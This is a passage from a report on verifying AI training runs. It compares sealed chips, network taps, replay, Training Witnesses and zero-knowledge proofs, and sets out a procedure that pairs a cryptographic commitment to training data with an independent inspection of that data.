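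Protected hardware would reduce the need to trust the developer's record. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on them and can provide a signed report of the software in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger version, in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Any attempt to open the case would erase the key that the second processor uses to sign its reports. The chip could then certify a training run without revealing the data.

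Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but say several technical problems remain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect such custom chips to take six to ten years. The auditor would also have to trust whoever designed and manufactured the chips, so Petrie and colleagues want an open design that anyone can inspect.

Baker and colleagues also consider devices that could be added to existing chips, such as network taps and power meters. They conclude that a determined state could probably get around both these devices and the chip features until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work against people willing to lie. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers network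 taps combined with replay in a sealed facility, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | the developer's honesty | very low | tools in use for ordinary software |
| Replay from saved checkpoints | that the developer has not designed the data to pass | large storage, plus the replay | research systems |
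| Training Witnesses | the recording program and the starting weights | up to 19 per cent more time in the largest test | tested up to 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every update | the mathematics and the proof software | seconds to minutes per update, even for small networks | small networks and single fine-tuning steps |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proof | the same, plus the network devices | estimated 2 to 10 per cent during training | design only |
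| Sealed chips | the chip's design and manufacture | unknown | design only |

### Combining a proof with an inspection

None of these methods can show whether the training data is dangerous. Even a perfect proof would show only that a model came from a particular dataset, and a dataset full of weapon recipes would pass, so somebody still has to examine the data. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about international rules: verifying that a developer obeyed a technical rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer.

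A developer could combine the two checks as follows:

1. Before training, it commits to the starting weights, the training code and the data for every stage. It publishes the root of the Merkle tree.
2. An independent auditor examines the data inside a secure system, using random samples and targeted searches. The auditor also recomputes the root from the files, to make sure they are the ones the developer committed to.
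3. The developer trains the model while a system such as Training Witnesses records every update and the auditor's software verifies the record.
4. The developer commits to the final weights, and the auditor confirms that they match the end of the record.
5. The auditor publishes the root, the fingerprint of the weights, the error rates of the search and a list of anything the developer refused to show.

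Someone who later downloads the weights could compare them with the published fingerprint. If the fingerprint matched, they would know that the auditor had inspected this model's training data, and how thoroughly, without seeing any hazardous documents themselves.

The inspection is probably the weakest part. A sampling audit of a billion documents can miss thousands of hazardous ones, and the proof will still hold because it covers those documents too. A dishonest developer could also disguise hazardous documents, for instance by replacing key terms with code words and explaining the code in another file. The hashes would still match because the developer did train on the disguised text.

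Some training data don't exist when the developer makes its commitment. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates answers during training. The developer can commit in advance to the tasks and the scoring program, but the auditor would have to inspect the answers as they accumulate or after the run. If a separate model does the scoring, its training data matter too.

A developer could also follow the whole procedure and then fine-tune the model on something else. With an open-weight model, anyone could notice that the new weights no longer matched the published fingerprint. When a company offers only an interface, users never see the weights, so the company would have to prove that each answer came from the committed model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters,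 and a chatbot makes such a pass for every token it writes. Letting the auditor check the company's servers without notice would take less computation.
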